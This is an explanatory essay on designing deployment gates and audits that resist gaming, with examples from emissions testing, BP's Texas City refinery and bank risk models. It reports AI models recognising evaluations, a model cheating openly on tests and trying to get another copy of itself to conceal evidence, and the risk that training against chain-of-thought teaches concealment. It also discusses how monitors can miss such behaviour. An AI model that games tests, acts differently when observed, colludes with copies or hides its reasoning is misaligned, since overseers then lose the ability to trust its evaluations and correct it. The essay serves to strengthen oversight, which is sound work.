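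A designer should decide how to score cheating before the test begins and require the result under all three scoring rules. If a gate allowed release only for time horizons below 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under one rule and fail under the other two. The board should treat this split as missing evidence, not as a pass. The designer also has to fix the model's instructions in advance, because METR believes their exact wording can change how often a model cheats.

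### Recognising a test without being told

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anybody intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured this ability. Given one record of a test and one of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried, rated the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now more than a year old, and in June 2026 METR observed that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

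Volkswagen's software recognised tests and behaved differently during them, but a model might notice that a task looks artificial and still act as it would have anyway. To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare similar tasks that differ only in whether the model takes them for a test. Ulurmak and Kurban ask anyone who claims that a model recognises evaluations to state the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring method. Without those details, readers can mistake a few striking remarks from a model for a general habit.

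A good result from a model that recognises tests is hard to interpret because it fits all three cases in the table at the start. For example, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result in OpenAI's own test of unauthorised behaviour, but not in the AI Security Institute's simulations. OpenAI's training may have worked only for situations like those in its own test, the two tests may have measured different things, or the model may have recognised one of them more easily. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

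METR found the open cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that the system has improved or that the monitoring has stopped working. METR says that distinguishing between the two requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

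### Hidden, changing and realistic tests

A hidden test prevents developers from fitting a system to particular questions. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade them, though it concedes that this takes a lot of resources. The questions stay secret only if the review office runs the test on its own computers, because an operator that runs the system itself can record the questions and train on them before the next attempt.

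A secret test, like a secret formula, makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. The review office can reduce the risk of missing mistakes by asking independent experts to attempt the tasks first and by publishing each set of questions after retiring it.

Changing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks and lets the office measure narrow fitting. Suppose the hospital replaces 200 of its 1,000 test images each year, and the X-ray system scores 0.94 on the 800 old images and 0.86 on the 200 new ones. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to luck. But the new images might be harder, which the office can check by running an older system whose developers saw neither set. If that system does equally well on both, the X-ray system's lower score on the new images probably comes from narrow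 fitting.

Europe's emissions tests show why tests have to keep changing. The switch to a new test in 2017 immediately reduced the gap between official and real-world emissions, but the new test then stayed the same and the gap began to grow again. Carmakers benefit from a stable test because they plan years ahead and need to know what they must achieve. A designer can keep a test's subject and difficulty stable, and announce both, while changing the individual questions.

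Realistic conditions help prevent systems from detecting a test as well as being fitted to it, because they remove the signs that mark it as a test. They also make the results noisier. In 2017, road tests by car magazines, motoring clubs and a testing company found gaps of 32% to 48% between official and real emissions. Tietge and colleagues attribute the spread to small samples and differences in method, and note that traffic and weather also affect such measurements. Laboratory tests are repeatable but don't reproduce normal driving conditions. A deployment gate can use both kinds of test, with controlled tests to compare systems and realistic ones to check whether the controlled results hold in practice.

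The hospital could mix images with known diagnoses into the X-ray system's ordinary work without marking them as tests. Staff would have to keep these results out of patients' records. For an AI agent, the office could build tests from records of real tasks instead of inventing situations that look like an examination. It could then ask the model to distinguish the tests from real work. If the model really tries and does no better than chance, it is unlikely to be behaving well because it recognises the tests.

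### Measures kept out of training and promotion

Every remedy so far makes the test harder to prepare for. A designer can also keep some measures out of both the system's training and the decision to release it.

The most important example for current AI models is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A developer could penalise a model during training whenever this reasoning mentions cheating. The model could then avoid the penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. If the grading program scores only the model's finished work, honest reasoning does not lower the score. METR credits OpenAI with refraining from training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

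Using a measure to choose which version of a model to release can make the measure less useful, even if the developer keeps it out of training. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions, 50 of which misbehave, and the chain of thought reveals the misbehaviour in 45 of them. Discarding those 45 is a large benefit, because it reduces the share that misbehave from half to about 9%, or five of the remaining 55. But the chain of thought is now useless for finding those five, because the developer has removed every version in which it revealed a problem. If the developer repeats the process using the methods that produced the remaining versions, it may produce more versions that misbehave without revealing it in their chain of thought.

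Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, make a similar argument about models' self-reports. They had language models play Contexto, a word game that ranks every guess by how close its meaning is to a hidden target word. With each guess, the model stated the probability that the guess would rank in the top 100. A program kept the best guesses and had the model develop them further, but it ignored the stated probabilities.

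The models were badly overconfident. One gave its guesses an average 47.7% chance of reaching the top 100, but only 10.0% did. Across the three models tested this way, the stated chances were 4.8 to 9.3 times too high. They were still somewhat informative, because guesses with higher stated chances tended to rank better. The model with the least accurate probabilities was the best at separating its better guesses from its worse ones. Keeping a measure out of selection therefore avoids rewarding the model for distorting it, but doesn't make the measure accurate.

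Pan and colleagues warn that rewarding accurate reports, the obvious remedy for overconfidence, would turn the stated probability into a target. They say their audit worked because the reports had no effect on which guesses survived. They did not test the warning, but a model could earn such a reward without giving useful reports. If 10% of its guesses succeed, it can state 10% every time, which makes its average probability exactly right but doesn't help anyone tell good guesses from bad ones. It could also propose hopeless words and correctly predict that they would fail.

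Pan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, two ways to use self-reports without corrupting them. The program could select on a report whose grading is hidden from the model, or grade the reports on separate guesses that never affect selection. The second seems safer because selection can favour a way of reporting even if the model has no information about the grading.

A measure that never affects a decision also protects nobody directly. If the chain of thought shows that a system is planning serious harm, the board can't release the system just to preserve the measure. It could decide in advance how serious a finding has to be before it intervenes, and otherwise keep the measure out of its decisions. When it intervenes, it should tell the operator to find and fix the cause rather than train the system until the warning disappears. Each use makes the measure a little less trustworthy,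 so the office should have another in reserve.

Europe's fuel meters show both the benefit and the drawback of keeping a measure separate from regulatory targets. They have recorded the fuel consumption of new cars since 2021, but the EU's CO2 targets still depend only on official values. Carmakers have therefore had little reason to influence the readings, which showed how wrong the official figures for plug-in hybrids were. Díaz and colleagues found that these cars emitted 265% more than their official value if registered in 2021 and 401% more if registered in 2023. The problem grew worse over those two years even as regulators' evidence of it became clearer.

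The EU plans to correct the assumed share of electric driving in 2027, and the European Commission has to consider adjusting carmakers' results according to the meter readings. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled. It also cites an analysis by the campaign group Transport and Environment, in which plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre against an official figure of 24. Using the readings would give carmakers a reason to cut their cars' emissions on the road, but also a reason to influence the readings, many of which they collect and send to the Commission themselves.

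## Finding out whether the score still tracks safety

Europe's regulators could see official emissions figures drift away from real ones because somebody kept collecting fuel readings after the cars had passed. A hospital that runs a deployment gate needs similar records. A score that predicted safety when the gate opened may predict little three years later, once operators have learned how to raise it. Six checks can reveal the change, though each can also give a false alarm:

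| Check | Data needed | Warning | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores near the threshold | Every submitted score, including refusals | Far more systems just above the threshold than just below it | Teams repair their systems until they reach the threshold, and only then submit them |
| Scores against outcomes | Average scores and rates of harm, year by year | Scores rise but harm does not fall | Harm takes years to appear, systems take on harder work, or staff report more of the harm |
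| Gated against held-back measures | Both measures for every submitted system | The two agree less than they did before the gate | The comparison leaves out refused systems, or the held-back measure has become noisier |
| Random back-checks | Repeat measurements on a random sample of passes | Repeats fall below the threshold more often than measurement error explains | The system or its surroundings changed after the audit |
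| Calibration by score band | Each system's score at release and its later record | Systems fail more often than their band implies | Hospitals give the highest-scoring systems the hardest cases |
| Scope and type of evidence | Every version of the claims and the list of evidence | The score rises as a claim narrows or as documents replace measurements | The auditor dropped a faulty test, or the intended use really changed |

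Somebody outside the release team should run these checks on fixed dates. Before looking at the data, that person should write down how large a change counts as a warning and what evidence would show that the cause is innocent. Otherwise, anyone who wants to keep the score can choose an innocent cause afterwards. The records may also be hard to assemble. Srivastava and Sah point out that the teams responsible for model risk, daily operations and business results often monitor the same system separately, so nobody has all the evidence.

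### A jump at the threshold

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, devised a widely used test for scores that bunch at a cutoff. The analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff, and counts the scores in each. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side separately, giving most weight to the bins closest to the cutoff. The size of the jump is

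θ = ln(f₊) − ln(f₋)

where f₊ and f₋ are the heights of the two curves at the cutoff. If there is no jump, θ is zero. If scores just above the cutoff are twice as common as scores just below it, θ is about 0.69.

McCrary tried the test on the US House of Representatives. In 16,917 House elections, the distribution of the Democratic candidate's margin over the strongest rival showed no jump at zero, as one would expect when thousands of voters cannot coordinate. In 35,052 votes by the members themselves, the distribution of the share voting in favor jumped at the 50% line (θ = 0.52). Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. Members can trade votes, and bills that will narrowly pass are the most likely to reach the floor.

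A gate can show the same pattern if teams test privately and submit only when they expect to pass. The office can distinguish this practice from gaming by remeasuring the systems just above the threshold. If the teams made real repairs, the repeat measurements should confirm the original scores.

Few gates will have enough submissions for a sensitive test. The standard error of θ is roughly

√[4.8 × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (n × h)]

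where n is the number of scores and h is the width of the window on each side of the cutoff. Suppose honest scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00, which makes both heights 5, and the office uses a window of 0.05. With 1,000 submissions the standard error is about 0.20, and the estimated jump has to reach about 47% before the test can distinguish it from chance. With 200 submissions, scores just above the threshold have to be 2.4 times as common as scores just below it. With 40 the ratio is almost seven, and the approximation is no longer reliable anyway.

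When a gate has assessed only a few systems, its operators can count how many scored just above the threshold and how many just below. If twelve systems scored within 0.01 of the threshold and each was equally likely to fall on either side, the probability that eleven or more would pass is about 0.3%.

Finding no jump at the threshold is weak evidence that nobody manipulated the scores. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies and in over 44% of them could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. The test also misses manipulation in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers fail some pupils who had just passed and pass an equal number who had just failed, so the counts stay level. An office that lifted favoured operators over the threshold and marked down as many rivals would also leave no jump. The test would also miss scores that operators had pushed far above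 the threshold, as some Colombian municipalities pushed theirs far below it.

### How many passes to back-check

Back-checks exposed false readings in Gujarat, and they need fewer cases than the density test. If a fraction f of passes are false and a back-check always detects a false pass, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When 10% of passes are false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. The number rises quickly as false passes become rarer:

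| Share of passes that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a large pool of passes. If only 40 systems have passed and four of them are false, 21 checks are enough, because each check removes one system from the pool. The figures also assume that checking a false pass always exposes it. If a check detects only 60% of the false passes it examines, the office needs 49 checks instead of 29. If the check misses the same failures as the audit, no number of checks will reveal them.

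If the office finds one false pass, it knows that the problem exists but not how large it is. If three of 29 checks fail, the true share of false passes could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If none fail, it could still be almost 10%.

The office may want to check some systems more often than others, such as those close to the threshold, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose 100 systems passed, 20 of them narrowly. The office checks all 20 and finds four false passes, then checks a random eight of the other 80 and finds one. The raw rate is five in 28, or 18%. But each of the eight represents ten systems, so the one false pass among them counts as ten, and the better estimate is 14 false passes in 100, or 14%. That estimate is very uncertain because ten of the 14 come from a single finding.

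The same weighting is central to Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, who study how to supervise an AI system that makes many separate decisions. Their program sends every decision with a confidence below a moving threshold to an expert, and spot-checks the rest with a small probability γ. Without the spot checks it would never learn about errors the system makes confidently. Each error it finds moves the threshold, in proportion to a step size η. They prove that the share of errors escaping review differs from the chosen target by at most

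(1/η + 1/γ) / N

where N is the expected number of errors. The proof needs no assumption about how the errors arise. If η and γ are both 0.1 and the system makes 1,000 errors, the share is within two percentage points of the target. If it makes ten errors, the bound is 200 percentage points, which says nothing. A hospital could therefore use this method on the thousands of images its X-ray system reads each month, but not on the few dozen systems that pass its gate.

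### Bands, held-back measures and changes in the file

To check calibration by band, the office groups released systems by score and compares each group's failure rate with the rate its scores implied. Suppose the hospital reads a score as the chance that a system will go a year without a serious fault. Fifty systems scored about 0.92 and fifty about 0.96, so about four of the first group and two of the second should fail. If four of the first group and six of the second fail, the higher band's scores are probably too high, since six or more failures would occur only 1.4% of the time if the true failure rate were 4%. These figures do not show that the higher band is worse than the lower one, because a difference between four and six failures could easily be luck. Before concluding that the score is at fault, the office should compare systems that did similar work.

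The office can watch how well the score agrees with a held-back measure, one that affects neither training nor promotion. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.7 across all submissions, both follow a normal distribution, and the gate passes the higher-scoring half. Among the systems that pass, the correlation is only about 0.5, even if nobody has gamed anything, because the gate has removed most of the variation in the score. An office that compares this year's passes with all of last year's trial systems will find a decline every time. To avoid this, it should take the held-back measure on refused systems too.

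Changes in the audit file are the easiest thing to monitor because they require no outcome data. Suppose a team's spring file contained twelve measured results and three written declarations and scored 0.91. Its autumn file contains seven measured results and eight declarations and scores 0.93. The office can rescore both files using only the items they share. If the score on those items fell from 0.91 to 0.89, the entire rise came from the change in evidence. There may be a good reason for the change, such as a test that turned out to be faulty, but the team should have to give it before the new score counts. The office should also check for old evidence, such as a security review from two versions ago that describes software that no longer exists.

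### Alarm settings that nobody has tested

Some software already automates such checks. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a system that runs teams of AI agents and has other models judge their work. A "Goodhart detector" watches the judges' scores. It raises an alarm if:

- the entropy of the judges' verdicts, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below 0.3;
- stated confidence and observed accuracy differ by more than 0.15 over 50 evaluations;
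- scores grow more than 1.5 times as fast as a separate model of reward predicts;
- redesigned teams converge on a few arrangements that please the judges.

At medium risk, the software replaces the judge. At high risk, it discards the results and repeats the evaluation with new judges. These responses are sensible, but Bhardwaj reports no experiment in which the detector caught someone gaming the judges. The thresholds are configurable defaults chosen to keep false alarms low, and designers should treat them as untested.

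Arithmetic alone raises doubts about some of them. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, so it fails twice as often as that figure implies. Over 50 evaluations, the observed gap between confidence and accuracy would exceed 0.15 less than one time in five. A gate with 40 submissions a year would also take fifteen months to collect its first 50 results.

The entropy rule is unclear. Bhardwaj intends it to catch outputs on which the judges disagree sharply. If the formula uses the share of judges voting each way, entropy is lowest when they all agree, so unanimous votes would trigger the alarm. If it uses each judge's share of the total score, two judges' scores would have to differ by at least ten to one to trigger it.

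A separate monitor suspends a judge when the distribution of its scores has moved too far from where it began. It measures the distance by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and uses a limit of 0.877. Bhardwaj takes the limit from an earlier paper, which calibrated it on 18,000 agent sessions. *Qualixar OS* doesn't state which logarithm the software uses, and the maximum divergence depends on it. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.693, so the monitor could never suspend a judge. With logarithms to base 2 the maximum is 1, and 0.877 is still very high. For example, if some of a judge's scores moved to values it had never used before and the rest kept their old distribution, about 96% of the scores would have to move to reach the limit.

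An office can test any detector before relying on it. It could inflate some old audit files in known ways, then count how many of the inflated files the detector finds and how many unaltered files it flags.

### Rare harm and the Texas City refinery

If the score still tracks safety, harm should fall as scores rise. Suppose that, based on past records, this year's higher scores should come with a drop in missed tumours from 40 to 30 per 10,000 scans. A hospital group that reads 100,000 scans a year should then see about 300 misses instead of 400, a difference too large to be explained by chance. A hospital that reads 5,000 should see about 15 instead of 20, but chance could easily hide a change that small or produce one when safety hasn't improved.

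Even a large group provides too little data on rarer harms. If 300 independent deployments have no serious incidents, the office can conclude with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the next 300 deployments would bring three serious incidents on average, so a perfect record is compatible with thirty expected deaths if each incident kills ten people. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 deployments without an incident. These figures also assume that the deployments are independent. If 300 hospitals run the same X-ray system, one hidden fault could affect them all, so their clean records are much weaker evidence than 300 separate trials.

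The office therefore has to count something more frequent than the harm itself, and it can easily count the wrong thing. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Before the explosion, BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. But injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. BP's rates had improved significantly, and the company took this as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which examined safety management at all five of BP's American refineries, concluded that this created "a false sense of confidence".

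The panel thought BP had a relatively effective system for preventing individual injuries, and it did not accuse the company of faking its injury rates. Checking the injury figures might have confirmed all of them without giving any warning of an explosion. Handrails and careful driving reduce falls and collisions, but they do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken alarm.

BP also had better data from tracking some measures relevant to process safety, but the panel found that it apparently did not understand or accept what those measures indicated. Equipment inspections were overdue, and auditors kept finding the same faults. In its final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, quotes "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005.

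BP combined figures from its refineries as it passed them up to senior managers, so the formal reports no longer showed each refinery separately. If four refineries had 2% of their inspections overdue and a fifth had 22%, the average would be only 6%. A hospital group that averages results across its hospitals would hide its worst one in the same way.

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the US workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, although there were fatal accidents there between 1985 and 2005.

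Baker's panel recommended that BP track both leading indicators, which measure whether safeguards are working, and lagging indicators, which count what has already gone wrong. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, so its report does not prove that better indicators would have prevented it. For the X-ray system, a leading indicator could be the share of urgent alerts that reach a doctor within an hour, and a lagging indicator could be the number of tumours that the system missed but a radiologist caught in time. Both track problems that could lead to the harm the hospital fears, unlike a count of complaints about the system's speed, however easy that is to collect.

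### What banks do when their forecasts look worse

Bank supervisors have a formal procedure for checking a self-reported score against outcomes. Each bank estimates its value at risk, here the trading loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors then count exceptions, the days on which the actual loss was larger. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, up to four exceptions in the past year put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The bank must hold capital equal to its ten-day value at risk times a multiplier, which is 3 in the green zone and rises through the yellow zone to 4 in the red.

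The zones allow for luck. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions, but it has about an 11% chance of producing five or more. A model that is wrong twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. With evidence this weak, a gradual increase in required capital makes more sense than an immediate ban.

But a gradual penalty may be too small to deter a large understatement. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is £10 million, so that it should hold £30 million. If it reports £5 million and its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about 31 exceptions a year, which puts it far into the red zone, but it will still have to hold only £20 million. If the multiplier were the only penalty, the bank would gain from lying even after supervisors had caught it. In practice, supervisors can also impose closer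 scrutiny and the costs that come with it.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly records from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 an accurate model would produce. But the average rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, then fell to 0.15 afterwards.

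Everybody's models failed to predict the losses in the crisis, so the rise in exceptions alone does not show that banks were hiding risk. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with itself over time and removed changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall quarterly average. A bank short of capital gains most from reporting less risk today, and any penalty comes later, when it may be able to raise money more cheaply.

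Banks that lose capital might also have models that are getting worse. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Their incentives also differ, because a bank in the yellow zone already faces extra scrutiny and so has less to lose from another exception.

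*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern without waiting for losses. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. A review office could copy this comparison by having the same system scored by two teams, only one of which needs it released.

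These results suggest splitting every calibration check by how badly the operator needed to pass, because a score that is accurate on average may be least accurate for the operators under the most pressure. The office could compare systems submitted by companies short of money, or in the month before an announced launch, with the rest. The penalty for a false report should also rise with each offence, so that an operator that has already filed one still has a reason not to file another.

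### When the score fails

Once a warning survives the search for an innocent cause, the office has several responses to choose from, and it can combine them.

Narrowing a deployment is the quickest response and the easiest to reverse. The hospital could limit the X-ray system to adult scans from familiar machines and have a radiologist read every image again. This takes up radiologists' time, and patients outside the limits lose whatever benefit the system gave them. Full withdrawal protects patients better from the system's errors, but it can also cause harm if the hospital has cut staff or radiologists have lost practice, so the hospital should keep a working fallback from the start. Narrowing is appropriate when the office has not yet explained a warning, and withdrawal when there is evidence of serious danger.

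Re-auditing earlier passes makes sense when a fault in the score may have let other bad systems through. Suppose each re-audit costs £50,000, a false pass does £9 million of harm if nobody intervenes, and a re-audit prevents 40% of that harm on average, because it misses some false passes and finds others late. Re-auditing a false pass then saves £3.6 million on average, so re-auditing every system that passed pays if more than about 1.4% of them are false passes. The office should start with the systems that could do the most harm and those that could have used the same trick. It should also re-audit a random sample of the others, in case there are other tricks.

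Replacing a component fixes a known weakness, such as a test set that leaked. But the new component has no track record, and new scores can't be compared with old ones. The office can reduce both problems by measuring both components on the same systems for a few months. Teams that prepared honestly for the old test have to gather new evidence. Replacement also does little good if operators can game the new component as easily as the old one.

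The office can also make the score advisory. The board would still see it, but would have to give reasons based on the underlying evidence before releasing a system. If Campbell was right that distortion grows with reliance on a measure, operators should then have less reason to distort the score. Some of their effort will shift to lobbying or flattering board members. Decisions will also become slower and harder for operators to predict. Making the score advisory is the right response when several components have failed at once or nobody can say what the score still measures, but it won't help if the board keeps approving every system that scores above 0.90.

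All of these responses depend on people reporting what goes wrong, and a badly designed gate discourages them. Suppose each reported incident lowers a system's score by 0.02 and the release threshold is 0.90. A team at 0.93 can report one incident and stay above the threshold, but a second report would take it to 0.89. If staff reported 80% of 50 incidents last year and 40% of 80 this year, the board saw 40 reports last year and 32 this year. The score would improve even though incidents had risen by 60%. At BP, Baker's panel thought that incidents and near misses were probably under-reported, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on the company's executives to set up a better reporting programme.

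The office can estimate how many incidents go unreported by having a reviewer read a random sample of patient records. If the reviewer found 25 incidents and staff had reported ten of them, that would suggest a reporting rate of about 40%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 61%. The office should judge trends in harm by the number of reports corrected for underreporting, not by the raw count.

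The hospital can also leave promptly reported incidents out of the score and penalise only those that somebody else discovers. The team would then risk the promotion by hiding an incident, whereas reporting it would lead to an investigation and a repair. The team would still have some incentive to hide serious harm, because a report of it must still be able to stop a deployment. The hospital should therefore collect some of its evidence from sources the team does not control, such as later cancer diagnoses and complaints from patients.
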